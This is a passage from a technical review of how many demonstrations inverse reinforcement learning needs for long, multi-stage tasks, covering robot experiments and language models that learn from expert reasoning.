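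None of these works varied task length while keeping everything else the same. Jiang and colleagues tested two short tasks and four long ones. The model averaged 32% on the short tasks with 50 demonstrations each and 8% on the long ones with 100 each. But the long tasks also involved more objects and more coordination between the arms, so the difference can't be attributed to length alone.

Other results from Jiang and colleagues suggest that a few difficult moments caused the failures. Successful runs of the peg task took about 240 steps, fewer than the 300 in the tea task. The researchers trained small specialist policies by reinforcement learning and used them only in the phases that required precision, such as lining up the peg, while the fine-tuned model handled the rest. This combination succeeded in all 30 trials of every task, including the two where the model alone had always failed.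 The model had evidently learned the other stages well enough from 100 human demonstrations.

A specialist that controlled the whole peg task did badly, so practice with a success signal wasn't enough by itself when the task was long. The robot learned to reach the difficult phase from demonstrations and to complete it through practice.

Human corrections also improved success rates more than extra demonstrations did, which fits the theory of compounding error. Jiang and colleagues tested a version of DAgger in which a person takes over when the robot is about to fail. After 100 demonstrations and 50 runs with these corrections, the robot succeeded at table clearing 63% of the time, compared with 30% after 300 ordinary demonstrations. In peg insertion, the success rate rose from 0% to 63%.

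Failures can also cluster in one stage of a much longer task. *FurnitureVLA* (2026) fine-tuned π0.5 on 500 demonstrations for each piece of simulated furniture. For the chair, failures were concentrated in the fifth sub-task, where both arms must lift and attach a side frame. Measuring a task's length by its number of sub-tasks hides this, because a difficult stage and an easy one each count once.

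### The missing experiment

No known IRL experiment varies both the number of human demonstrations and the number of sub-tasks. Ibarz and colleagues come closest to varying the number of demonstrations, but they used a fixed set of games and gave the learner thousands of comparisons. Nobody can therefore say from data how many more human demonstrations IRL needs when a task gains a sub-task.

The experiment would need to separate the effect of having more stages, and so more places to fail, from any change in how hard each stage is to learn. If a robot completes each stage 90% of the time, independently of the others, it completes a ten-stage task only 35% of the time. To complete all ten stages 90% of the time, it needs a success rate of about 99% per stage. If the failure rate at each stage falls in proportion to 1/N, where N is the number of demonstrations, reaching 99% takes ten times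 as many demonstrations as reaching 90%. The experiment could use this tenfold increase as a baseline. IRL would have an advantage if it needed a smaller increase, for instance because the same reward features applied to several stages.

The stages would have to be about equally difficult, or a single hard one could dominate the result, as in peg insertion. Researchers would also need to train behaviour cloning on the same recordings and report environment steps separately.

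Collecting demonstrations of long tasks would be slow. In *Res-HIL* (2026), 100 demonstrations took about 30 minutes for putting a peg in a hole, 45 minutes for inserting a vent and 60 minutes for handling a cable, the longest of the three tasks. At the peg task's rate of 18 seconds per demonstration, 300 demonstrations of a task with ten such stages would take 15 hours.

Demonstration quality might also change over that time. Ajanović, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *Sequentially Teaching Sequential Tasks (ST)^2*, note that people get tired when teaching long tasks, which makes failure more likely. They had 16 people teach a robot to restock shelves, either by demonstrating the whole task at once or by going step by step. An experiment on task length would have to control for this fatigue, for example by limiting each session to the same number of minutes, because otherwise its results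 would mix the effects of task length and fatigue.

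## What reduces the number of demonstrations a long task needs?

Recording demonstrations of long tasks is slow, so needing fewer of them saves time. Choosing informative environments can reduce the number, if an engineer can change the environment. Expert resets reduce only the number of environment steps, not the number of demonstrations. Most other methods supplement the demonstrations with information such as the task's stages, a ranking of runs or a language model's general knowledge. Some of this information can come from the demonstrations themselves, but often a person has to supply it.

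### Finding the stages in the recordings

Drivers who parallel park change their motion at about the same points. They pull up beside the car in front, then reverse into the gap. Krishnan, Garg and colleagues (2016), in *HIRL*, use such shared changes to split a task into sub-tasks:

1. Cut the recordings into short windows and group the windows in which the car moves in a similar way.
2. Mark each moment at which a recording passes from one group to another.
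3. Look for marks from different recordings that lie close together in place and time. Each cluster of marks becomes a sub-goal.
4. Add a list of k zeros and ones to the state, one for each sub-goal. An entry changes to 1 when the learner reaches that sub-goal, provided that it has already reached the one before.
5. Run maximum entropy IRL with the entries of this list as extra reward features.

A few recordings can be enough for the first three steps, because the algorithm only has to detect that the motion changed, not learn how the car responds to its controls.

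The list in step 4 gives the learner a memory of completed stages. In one test, an agent on a grid had to visit two goals in order, with a narrow passage between them. The right direction in the passage depends on whether the agent has already visited the first goal, so a learner that sees only its position can't choose correctly, however many demonstrations it has. A learner with the memory learned the right sequence from five demonstrations.

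The parking task had noisy steering and a limit of 200 steps, and each learner again had five demonstrations. After 1,250 practice runs, HIRL parked successfully 93% of the time, compared with 60% for ordinary IRL, which lacked the stages. When Krishnan and colleagues hid the car's speed from the learner, HIRL reached 86% after 2,000 runs, while ordinary IRL stayed below 10%. HIRL's memory made up for some of the missing information by indicating whether the car should be pulling up or backing in.

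HIRL mainly saved environment steps. It reached 80% success at parking in 32% fewer steps than maximum entropy IRL, and across all the tests it learned up to six times as fast. The evidence on demonstrations comes mostly from a comparison with behaviour cloning. Cloning needed 40 demonstrations to park as well as HIRL did after 250 practice runs, though without the steering noise cloning parked perfectly after five demonstrations. When the task was swinging up a two-link pendulum, cloning overtook HIRL only once it had 25 demonstrations. But cloning did no practice, so HIRL was partly substituting practice for demonstrations.

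Krishnan and colleagues also built a maze in which splitting the task into sub-goals slowed learning by 60%, because only one route leads to the exit and ordinary IRL already reveals it. In the parking task, splitting helped most when the gap between the parked cars was small.

HIRL needs no information about the task beyond the demonstrations and a set of features, but the learner must also practice the task. Its successor, *SWIRL* (Krishnan, Garg and colleagues, 2016), also finds the stages automatically, then learns a separate local reward for each. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* has the expert mark important states in addition to giving full demonstrations. This takes more of the expert's time but doesn't require the stages to show up as changes in motion.

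Methods that identify a task's stages help more with matching the person's behaviour than with recovering the reward, because it's possible to know where the stages are without knowing which ones the person values.

### Recording decisions instead of movements

A demonstrator can also give the stages directly by choosing what to do next and leaving the movements to a program. Crowley and colleagues did this in SPLASH, which they tested on a simulated game of capture the flag between two teams of two boats. A boat must reach the opponents' flag and bring it home without being tagged. Games lasted up to 12 minutes, or 7,200 simulator updates.

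Crowley and colleagues recorded 50 games in which a human player pressed keys for "attack", "flank", "avoid", "retreat", "guard", "tag" and "do nothing", and a pre-written controller steered the boat accordingly. The human won 47 of them. They trained two policies on these games by behaviour cloning. The policy that learned to choose among the seven commands won 99 of 100 games against a standard opponent, while the one that learned the steering actions won 2.

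The difference probably arises because a controller that heads for the flag corrects its own course, so small steering errors don't compound. The player's choices may also be easier to describe than the steering, which fits Foster and colleagues' finding that a simpler policy needs fewer demonstrations. Crowley and colleagues didn't vary the number of games, so their experiment doesn't show how many the steering policy would have needed to catch up. The method also requires a good controller for each command, which is easy to write for "go to the flag" but hard for "attach the side frame".

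### Ranking runs automatically

SPLASH also learns a reward from ranked runs, as T-REX does. Getting people to rank runs takes time, so it borrows a trick from an earlier method called D-REX. D-REX first clones the demonstrator, then runs the clone with more and more random actions mixed in, from 1% to 100%. It assumes that noisier runs are worse. A handful of demonstrations can therefore produce thousands of ranked pairs, at the price of environment steps. The reward is a neural network trained to make

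P(run j is better than run i) = exp(R_j) / (exp(R_i) + exp(R_j))

high whenever run j had less noise, where R is the total reward of a run. If run j scores 2 points more than run i, for example, this probability is 88%.

D-REX compares short excerpts, and the excerpt from the better run may not start earlier than the one from the worse run. This favours rewards that rise steadily over a run. That works for a robot that repeats the same stride but not for a game in which a team can lose its lead. SPLASH makes four changes:

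- It compares whole games, keeping one of every 40 time steps to save computation.
- It discards a pair if the supposedly better game had a lower score or a worse outcome.
- It trains the reward to be higher at the end of a won game than at the start, and lower at the end of a lost one.
- It penalises sudden jumps in the reward.

Crowley and colleagues trained SPLASH and D-REX on games in which at least half the commands were subject to random replacement, leaving out every game that scored above 2. They then tested the learned rewards on better games. SPLASH's predictions were much closer to the true scores than D-REX's. During a game, SPLASH's reward rose when the learner's team captured a flag and fell when the opponents did, while D-REX's fluctuated without a clear pattern.

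D-REX needs only demonstrations, practice and the assumption that noise makes runs worse. SPLASH also needs the score and result of every game, which already contain a lot of information about the reward. Crowley and colleagues have not yet trained a policy on the reward SPLASH learns. Their boats played three real games on the Charles River in Boston, winning one, losing one and drawing one, but the boats were using the cloned policy. It is therefore still unclear whether better rankings would fix T-REX's failures on maze-like Atari games.

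### Planning less far ahead

An IRL algorithm can sometimes learn more from the same data by pretending that the expert is short-sighted. In their work on the effective horizon, Xu and colleagues prove that, with probability at least 1−δ, the learner's loss of return from any state is at most

2R/(1−γ̂)² · √(log(|S||Π|/δ) / 2N) + R(γ₀−γ̂) / ((1−γ₀)(1−γ̂)).

- γ₀ is the expert's discount factor, and γ̂ is the one the learner uses.
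- R is the largest reward for one step.
- N is the number of state-action pairs in the data.
- |S| is the number of states.
- Π is the set of policies that are optimal for some candidate reward when the discount factor is γ̂.

The square-root term bounds the loss from estimating the reward with too little data. It shrinks as γ̂ falls, because errors in the reward add up over fewer steps. The other term is the loss from planning over too short a horizon, which is zero when γ̂ = γ₀ and grows as γ̂ falls.

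Suppose there are 100 states and four actions, any deterministic policy is possible, rewards go up to 1, γ₀ is 0.99 and δ is 0.05. The maximum return is then 100 points. With a million state-action pairs, the bound gives:

| Learner's γ̂ | Loss from errors in the reward | Loss from short-sightedness | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.90 | 2 | 90 | 92 |
| 0.97 | 19 | 67 | 86 |
| 0.99 | 171 | 0 | 171 |

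The best discount factor is about 0.97, which corresponds to looking 33 steps ahead instead of 100. With 100 million pairs, errors in the reward matter much less, and the true value of 0.99 gives the lowest total loss, 17 points. These numbers are far too pessimistic for planning an experiment, since a million pairs still allow a loss of 86 points out of 100. N also counts independently drawn pairs, but the pairs in a recorded run are not independent.

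Xu and colleagues argue that a short horizon also reduces overfitting by making Π smaller. They prove that Π contains a single policy when γ̂ = 0 and can contain nearly all policies when γ̂ is close to 1. Their proof requires all candidate rewards to agree on which action in each state has the highest immediate reward. If the rewards can disagree, even a learner with γ̂ = 0 can reproduce any deterministic policy by assigning a reward of 1 to that policy's actions and 0 to all others.

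The experiments support the main idea more strongly than the bound does. Xu and colleagues tested two algorithms, Ng and Russell's linear program and maximum entropy IRL, on four kinds of grid task. Two had a few rewarded goals, and in the other two the reward depended on nearby objects. The expert's discount factor was always 0.99, and with each amount of data, the learner chose the wrong action in the fewest states when its own discount factor was lower than that.

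The best value was high when data was very scarce, fell as the amount of data increased, and then rose again. Xu and colleagues explain that a learner with almost no data needs to look far ahead to work out what to do in states it hasn't seen. Overfitting becomes the main problem only once the learner has somewhat more data.

An engineer can choose γ̂ without knowing the expert's discount factor. Xu and colleagues tried 20 values, fitted a reward to 80% of the data with each, and kept the value that best predicted the expert's actions in the other 20%. This did almost as well as choosing with full knowledge of the expert's policy. The method needs only the demonstrations and the transition probabilities, but it multiplies the computation by about 20.

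These results seem to conflict with Hong and colleagues' finding that more accurate models of the demonstrator lead to more accurate rewards. But Hong and colleagues' learner estimated only one number, so it had little chance to overfit, and Xu and colleagues measured behaviour rather than the accuracy of the reward. A reward fitted with a short horizon has to give credit for intermediate steps to reproduce a long run, so it may transfer badly.

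No one has shown that a short horizon helps with tasks that have stages. In the grid tasks, the learner could get from any state to any other, and the researchers counted every wrong action equally. In a task with stages, one wrong action can make all the later ones useless. *Receding Horizon Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) describes an earlier method with a short planning horizon and proves that its total error grows only linearly with task length.

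### Letting a language model write the reward

Most reward functions that fit a set of demonstrations are ones no person would have. A language model has been trained on enough text to guess which are plausible. *GRACE* (Sapora, Hjelm and colleagues, 2026) gives a language model expert runs and random runs and has it write a reward function as a short Python program. The algorithm scores each program by how well it separates the expert's states from the non-expert ones. It then prompts the model to improve a program using the states that the program got wrong, and keeps the best programs each time. If necessary, it trains a policy on the best program and adds that policy's runs to the non-expert examples.

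Sapora and colleagues tested GRACE on BabyAI, a set of grid puzzles in which an agent has to find objects and open doors. GRACE had 8 demonstrations of each task, compared with 2,000 for GAIL. The table gives success rates for some of the tasks, including two that the team invented so that the language model couldn't have seen them.

| Task | True reward | GAIL, 2,000 demonstrations | GRACE, 8 demonstrations |
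|---|---|---|---|
| GoToRedBall | 100% | 35% | 100% |
| OpenTwoDoors | 100% | 37% | 100% |
| OpenMatchingDoor (new) | 79% | 20% | 35% |
| PlaceBetween (new) | 9% | 1% | 9% |
| One reward for many tasks | 95% | 31% | 92% |

This is the largest reduction in demonstrations among these methods, but GAIL's discriminator had to judge images, while GRACE's programs read a grid of numbers encoding the contents of each cell. A BabyAI run ends as soon as the agent succeeds, so both methods counted only the last state of each demonstration as a good example. GRACE therefore had to recognise a finished task, regardless of how many steps led to it. The demonstrations also came from a program that solves the puzzles optimally, not from people.

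A reward that correctly identifies success doesn't guarantee that a policy can learn the task. GRACE's rewards separated the expert's states from the others perfectly on every BabyAI task, yet the policy for OpenMatchingDoor succeeded only 35% of the time. On OpenTwoDoors, the agent at first got stuck partway despite a correct reward. The agent learned the task after the language model, given full expert runs, added rewards for progress.

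GRACE has no clear advantage when the state is a long list of numbers. On the simulated humanoid, GAIL with 200 demonstrations scored about 6,500 and GRACE about 5,900 at best. Sapora and colleagues suspect that language models have trouble reasoning about so many numbers, and expect neural networks to remain better for raw images. Each simulated walking task also took about 2,000 calls to the language model.

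GRACE learns from demonstrations and practice without a description of the task, but it also draws on the language model's extensive knowledge of doors, keys and programs. In terms of the theory, that knowledge replaces a huge set of candidate rewards with a few likely ones. GRACE also worked with recordings of people using the Android clock app. Given 8 to 12 demonstrations of each of three tasks, such as setting a timer, it again found a reward that separated the good examples from the bad ones.

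### Rewards for progress

A robot can also learn from other tasks what progress looks like. In *RoboLongR*, Chen, Cao and colleagues (2026) trained a network to estimate from the run so far how much of the task is complete. They trained it on 1,760 demonstrations of 88 simulated tasks and 4,000 recordings of real robots. For each new task, they trained a policy to imitate 20 demonstrations, then improved it with 200,000 steps of reinforcement learning, using the estimated progress as the reward.

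If the task is to put something in a drawer, a closed empty drawer looks like success. Chen and colleagues therefore gave the network a memory and trained it on demonstrations with two stages swapped, such as opening the drawer, closing it and then placing the object. They trained it to estimate zero progress from the first misplaced stage onwards. On new recordings, it scored the correct version higher than the swapped one 90% of the time, compared with 55% for ReWiND, an earlier method that learns from recordings played partly backwards.

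On 18 long tasks outside the training set, practice with RoboLongR raised average success from 7.8% after cloning to 31.8%. Average success was 22.6% after practice with ReWiND's reward and 6.8% after practice with only a success signal. RoboLongR's advantage over ReWiND was 14 points on tasks with a strict order and 4 points on tasks with a flexible one. RoboLongR's success fell to 24.3% without the swapped stages and to 28.9% without the memory. On a real robot with ten human demonstrations per task, it succeeded in 23 of 40 trials, compared with 10 for ReWiND.

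The 20 demonstrations per task don't include the 5,760 recordings used beforehand. Those recordings add another 320 per task when divided among the 18 new tasks, though this number would fall as more tasks were added. Chen and colleagues also didn't measure how many demonstrations cloning alone would need to reach 31.8%.

RoboLongR also requires a label showing whether each practice run succeeded. If three runs in a row fail despite high progress scores, it lowers the scores for all three, which can penalise stages that the robot completed correctly. Because the robot receives its progress score at every step and the run ends when it succeeds, it may get a higher total score by stopping just short of the goal. A robot trained on swapped stages may also learn to avoid an unusual order that would have worked.

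*ARM* (Mao, Yu and colleagues, 2026) gets more from existing recordings by labelling which parts helped. Annotators compare two moments in a recording and mark whether the robot made progress, lost progress or did neither between them. A network trained on these labels then labels the rest of the data. Behaviour cloning gives more weight to actions that led to progress and little or none to those that set the task back.

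ARM was tested on 972 recordings, about 20 hours in total, of a robot folding a towel. The task has eight stages, from pulling one towel out of a pile to putting it in a box. Ordinary behaviour cloning succeeded 62.1% of the time. Weighting the recordings with an earlier method, which needs people to mark the boundaries of each stage, raised success to 78.5%, and using ARM raised it to 99.4%. ARM's labels were also quicker to make, with an annotator labelling 250 samples in an eight-hour shift instead of 100.

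Since all three policies learned from the same recordings, poor use of the demonstrations must have caused most of the failures. This fits the idea that long human demonstrations nearly always contain slips. Mao and colleagues tested only one task and didn't test ARM with fewer recordings, so we don't know how many it could have saved.

ARM and RoboLongR both learn a reward, but neither infers what the demonstrator was trying to maximise. ARM relies on human labels, and RoboLongR relies on other tasks and a success signal. Both are closer to supervised learning of progress than to IRL in Ng and Russell's sense.

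### Knowing when to stop

Worst-case theorems are too pessimistic to help an engineer decide how many demonstrations to collect. *Autonomous Assessment of Demonstration Sufficiency via Bayesian Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Trinh, Chen and Brown, 2022) presents a method for a robot to determine when it has enough demonstrations.

The robot starts with a prior over rewards and updates it after each demonstration, on the assumption that the demonstrator is Boltzmann-rational. It then draws many rewards from the updated distribution. For each one, it calculates how much return its current policy would lose if that reward were the true one:

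regret = (best return − robot's return) / (best return − return of a random policy).

A regret of 0 means that the policy is optimal, and 1 means that it is no better than acting at random. The robot stops asking for demonstrations when, with high confidence, 95% of the plausible rewards would give it a regret below some limit, such as 0.1. It has only a sample of rewards, so it must allow for sampling error. If it draws 100 rewards, it can compare the second-highest regret with the limit, because that regret has about a 96% chance of being above the true 95th percentile.

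In a grid with 25 cells and four features, this estimate came close to zero after five or six demonstrations and was almost always at least as high as the true regret. However, each simulated demonstration in the grid tests was only one correct action in a random cell, while in the continuous tasks, such as landing a spacecraft, it was a complete run from a random starting state. The robot needed fewer demonstrations when it could choose the states in which the expert should act. In a study with human users, the robot reached the performance they asked for without needing perfect demonstrations.

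The number of demonstrations needed also depends on the situations the robot will face. In the chain with leftovers, a robot that will face only the usual situation can stop after one demonstration. If it must also handle days when the guest already has tea, its estimated regret stays high, and it would keep requesting repeats that add no information.

The test uses only demonstrations and a model of the environment, but it takes a lot of computation on long tasks because the robot has to find the best policy for every reward it samples. It also relies on an accurate model of the person, so a bias that the model leaves out could make the robot stop too early.

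## Does the same problem arise when language models learn from expert reasoning?

A worked solution to a maths problem is also a demonstration. Language models now learn from thousands of solutions written by people or by stronger models, and a single solution can be far longer than one run of the tea task.

### Text as a sequential task

Sun and van der Schaar describe text generation as a series of actions that each add one token to the text so far, so continuing "The color of the sky" with "is" and then "blue" takes two steps. The horizon H is the number of tokens the model writes. Recent experiments allow 2,000 to 4,000 tokens per answer, compared with 300 steps for heating tea. A discount factor γ below 1 favors shorter correct answers, while with γ = 1 a correct answer of 300,000 tokens scores the same as one of 300.

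Text is a much easier environment than a kitchen. The learner knows the transitions exactly, so practice takes only computing time. Expert resets only require copying a demonstration's text up to the point where the learner should restart.

Language models usually learn from expert text through supervised fine-tuning, which trains the model to assign higher probability to the expert's tokens. This is behaviour cloning with the log loss, so Foster and colleagues' bounds suggest that a longer horizon H need not require more demonstrations if the model can represent the expert's policy.

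The result of appending a given token is deterministic, so for a fixed set of candidate rewards, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's equivalence between min-max IRL and maximum likelihood holds for any number of demonstrations. The prompts are random, but this doesn't affect the equivalence if the learner practises on the same prompts that the expert answered. *Beyond Imitation* (2025) also shows that fine-tuning on tokens is equivalent to an IRL objective.

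Changing the objective therefore can't get more out of the same demonstrations. If IRL beats supervised fine-tuning, the gain must come from a different set of candidate policies, practice that corrects errors left by imperfect training, reuse of the learned reward, or extra information.

### Learning from written reasoning

Fanconi, Astorga and van der Schaar (2025), in *Learning Reasoning Rewards from Expert Demonstrations with Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, introduced a method called R-AIRL. They tested it on three sets of questions, each with its own experts:

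- GSM8K contains school maths problems with solutions written by people.
- MedReason contains medical exam questions, about 7,000 of them for training. Language models wrote the solutions and doctors checked their quality.
- MMLU-Pro contains difficult multiple-choice questions from many subjects, with solutions written by language models.

A second language model, the critic, estimates the probability D that each token belongs to good reasoning, and the token's reward is log D − log(1−D). A critic that only had to separate the expert's text from the learner's could rely on differences in style. To prevent this, Fanconi and colleagues also count the learner's solution as good if it reaches the same final answer as the expert's. The bad examples are the learner's other solutions and copies of expert solutions with errors added.

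The learner writes eight solutions to each question, and reinforcement learning makes the ones with above-average reward more likely. The table shows the percentage of new questions that each model answered correctly when the critic scored only the last token of each solution. In the last column, the reward came from checking the final answer.

| Questions and model | Supervised fine-tuning | R-AIRL | Checked answers |
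|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, Qwen2.5-7B | 70.1 | 85.8 | 89.0 |
| GSM8K, Llama3.1-8B | 66.6 | 80.6 | 83.3 |
| GSM8K, Qwen3-4B | 76.6 | 90.4 | 91.6 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen2.5-7B | 48.1 | 48.5 | 53.5 |
| MMLU-Pro, Llama3.1-8B | 47.2 | 43.3 | 48.4 |
| MMLU-Pro, Qwen3-4B | 53.9 | 55.6 | 57.1 |
| MedReason, Qwen2.5-7B | 65.4 | 67.1 | 69.2 |
| MedReason, Llama3.1-8B | 79.5 | 77.6 | 82.8 |
| MedReason, Qwen3-4B | 67.4 | 68.9 | 71.8 |

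R-AIRL beat supervised fine-tuning in seven of the nine comparisons, but the gain was large only on GSM8K. Reinforcement learning with checked answers did best in all nine.

Some of R-AIRL's advantage comes from sorting the learner's solutions by whether they agree with the expert's answer, which gives the critic extra information. When a question has one right answer, agreeing with the expert is nearly the same as being correct, so the critic in effect learns from checked answers. With a smaller model on GSM8K, accuracy was 31% without this sorting and 56% with it.

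The learned reward is also useful after training. When the critic chose among 16 solutions to each question, accuracy rose in 26 of 27 settings. A critic that scores every token can help find mistakes. When Fanconi and colleagues inserted an error into a correct solution, the best critic's reward dropped most sharply within seven tokens of the error 81% of the time, compared with 33% by chance. However, the critic had trained on similar artificial errors.

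Rewards for every token are meant to show where a solution went wrong, which should matter most when solutions are long. But they made training unstable, and Qwen2.5-7B trained with them scored only 38% on GSM8K. There is also little evidence about harder problems, as both R-AIRL and supervised fine-tuning solved less than 5% of problems from AIME, a maths contest.

### Learning from answers alone

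Experts often publish an answer without the reasoning behind it. Supervised fine-tuning on such data teaches a model to answer immediately. Fitting a model that reasons first is harder, because the probability of an answer a to a question q is a sum over every possible reasoning text z:

π(a|q) = Σ_z π(a, z|q)

There are far too many such texts to add up. Cai, Ryabinin and Provilkov (2025), in *Escaping the Verifier*, use IRL to avoid the sum. They penalise the learner for moving away from the original model, π_ref. The best policy for a reward r then satisfies

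π(a|q) ∝ π_ref(a|q) · exp(r(a, q)/β),

where β sets the strength of the penalty. To make the expert's answers more probable, the algorithm raises the reward for those answers and lowers it for answers sampled from the learner. The objective is still maximum likelihood, but the candidate policies now include ones that reason before answering.

Their practical method, RARO, replaces this reward with a critic that compares the expert's answer with the learner's. The critic reasons in writing, then picks one as the expert's or declares a tie. The learner earns 1 point if the critic picks its answer and 0.6 for a tie. Without ties, the critic would have to guess once the two answers were equally good, which would make the reward noisy. A single language model serves as both critic and learner.

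Cai and colleagues tested RARO on three tasks. In Countdown, the model has to combine four given numbers into an arithmetic expression that equals 24, and GPT-5 was the expert. DeepMath is a broad collection of maths problems with reference answers. The third task was writing poetry, where the experts were published poets and the score was how often GPT-5 preferred the model's poem to the poet's.

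| Task and model size | Demonstrations | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | RARO | Checked answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Countdown, 1.5 billion parameters | 131,000 | 2.0% | 40.7% | 54.4% | 57.7% |
| DeepMath, 7 billion | 103,000 | 44.2% | 42.3% | 57.5% | 66.2% |
| Poetry, 7 billion | 40,000 | 1.2% | 5.9% | 25.0% | – |

These totals include a small number of examples kept for testing. All the models were versions of Qwen2.5.

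Longer reasoning improved RARO's results. On Countdown, its accuracy rose from 33.1% with a limit of 256 tokens to 54.4% with 2,048. The model trained with the 2,048-token limit reached 61.3% when allowed 4,096 tokens in testing. The fine-tuned model stayed at 40.7% throughout. But this doesn't show that IRL works well on longer tasks, because the problems stayed the same. The learner used the extra tokens to try more combinations and discard the ones that failed. Those extra steps were optional, whereas a robot that must also add milk has to complete the steps this adds.

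In practice, RARO needed more training steps than reinforcement learning with checked answers because its critic had to learn what to reward. Each step also took 15% to 32% longer.

A later method came closer to the results of reinforcement learning with checked answers by using stronger judges and more training. *Learning to Reason from Reference Samples Alone* (Bou, Valdes-Aleman and colleagues, 2026) trains a separate judge to estimate the probability that a single answer came from the expert, and uses this probability as the learner's reward. With capable judges and enough training, the method matched reinforcement learning with checked answers on multiplication, a programming version of Countdown, and working out chemical formulas. On the Countdown version, training with a 32-billion-parameter judge gave better results than training with checked answers after 4,000 steps. However, Bou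 and colleagues trained their method for longer than the methods they compared it with.

### Rewarding each step of the reasoning

*rePIRL* (Wu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) learns a reward for every token. The expert, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, wrote four solutions to each of 7,000 maths problems and 7,000 programming problems, giving 28,000 demonstrations in each field. The learners, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen3-4B-Base, were limited to 3,000 tokens per solution.

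The algorithm raises the average reward of tokens in expert solutions and lowers it for the learner's. Standard IRL would first find the best policy for the current reward, which is too expensive for a language model. Wu and colleagues instead sample from the unfinished policy π and give each solution τ the weight

w = exp(r(τ)) / π(τ).

A solution counts for more if it has a high reward under the current reward function but the learner rarely writes it. This weighting partly corrects for the policy not yet being optimal for that reward function.

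In the main experiments, the learner also receives a reward for a correct final answer, weighted 10 to 20 times as heavily as the learned reward. The algorithm also treats the learner's own correct solutions as expert solutions. The results are therefore better evidence of what demonstrations add to a reward for correct answers than of how well learning from demonstrations works alone. The table gives average scores on five sets of maths problems and two sets of programming problems.

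| Model and field | Original model | Supervised fine-tuning | Checked answers | rePIRL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-3B, maths | 28.4 | 20.6 | 31.7 | 33.5 |
| Qwen2.5-3B, programming | 22.5 | 21.4 | 24.1 | 27.7 |
| Qwen3-4B, maths | 30.5 | 25.7 | 38.4 | 41.6 |
| Qwen3-4B, programming | 34.0 | 31.5 | 35.5 | 39.8 |

The lead over checked answers in maths is fragile. For the smaller model, about three quarters of it comes from solving three AIME problems instead of one. When Wu and colleagues averaged over 16 sampled solutions per problem, the lead shrank to 0.7 points for the smaller model and 1.2 for the larger.

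Supervised fine-tuning is also a weak baseline here because it left both models worse than they started. It did the same to the largest model on DeepMath. A method can therefore beat it partly by doing less damage to the model's existing abilities, without learning more from each demonstration.

A further test used only the learned reward to train the policy. The smaller model solved about 60% of the problems in MATH-500, one of the maths sets, compared with 46% originally, 52% after supervised fine-tuning and 64% with checked answers. In another experiment, the larger model practised only on problems it had failed to solve. It made early progress with a learned reward, but almost none for a long time with checked answers. Rewards for completed stages would help a tea-making robot explore in the same way.

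*Right in the Right Way* (2026) also combines a reward from checking answers with a reward based on human demonstrations. It multiplies the two, so a wrong answer gets no reward, however closely it resembles the expert's.

### What pretraining contributes

A robot learner that starts from nothing has to discover useful behaviour by chance. This would be hopeless for text. A vocabulary of 100,000 tokens allows 10^100 different texts of only 20 tokens, so looking for a correct solution by choosing tokens at random is like searching the tree of corridors.

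Pretraining on text removes most of this search. Even on Countdown, where the original model solved only 2% of problems, a group of 16 attempts would contain a correct one about 28% of the time if all problems were equally hard. Reinforcement learning can then reinforce those correct attempts. RARO's formula includes the original model as π_ref, so the reward only has to describe how the expert's answers differ from what the model would already write.

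The critic, too, can already do some arithmetic and recognise a bad argument, so it doesn't have to learn what good reasoning is from the demonstrations alone. When Cai and colleagues made the critic give its verdict without reasoning first, the verdict was always a tie and the learner stopped improving.

These advantages make it hard to say how efficiently IRL itself uses demonstrations. The language experiments used thousands of demonstrations, often over 100,000, while the robot experiments usually used at most a few hundred per task. Language models can write demonstrations easily, so researchers have had less reason to limit how many they use. None of the experiments with R-AIRL, RARO or rePIRL measured how results change with fewer demonstrations.

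### Agents that act in an environment

The transitions become more complicated when a language model uses tools. In the setting of *Revisiting DAgger in the Era of LLM-Agents* (2026), an agent might run a program or open a web page. The environment's response becomes part of the next state, so the agent can no longer work out that state by appending its own tokens.

If the environment always responds the same way to the same actions, as many programs do, IRL and maximum likelihood still agree on the demonstrations, but practice now requires running the environment. If its responses vary, as with live web pages, the luck term returns and the two methods can disagree.

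*Depth Before Breadth* (2026) notes that agents on long tasks typically get a reward only for the final outcome, so it is hard to tell which decisions mattered. Learned rewards for each step might help, but Wu and colleagues leave agent tasks to future work, and R-AIRL's per-token rewards were its least stable. *GLARE* (2026) applies adversarial imitation to long continuations of meetings, but no environment responds as the model writes them. It is still an open question how many expert runs an agent would need as its task gains stages.
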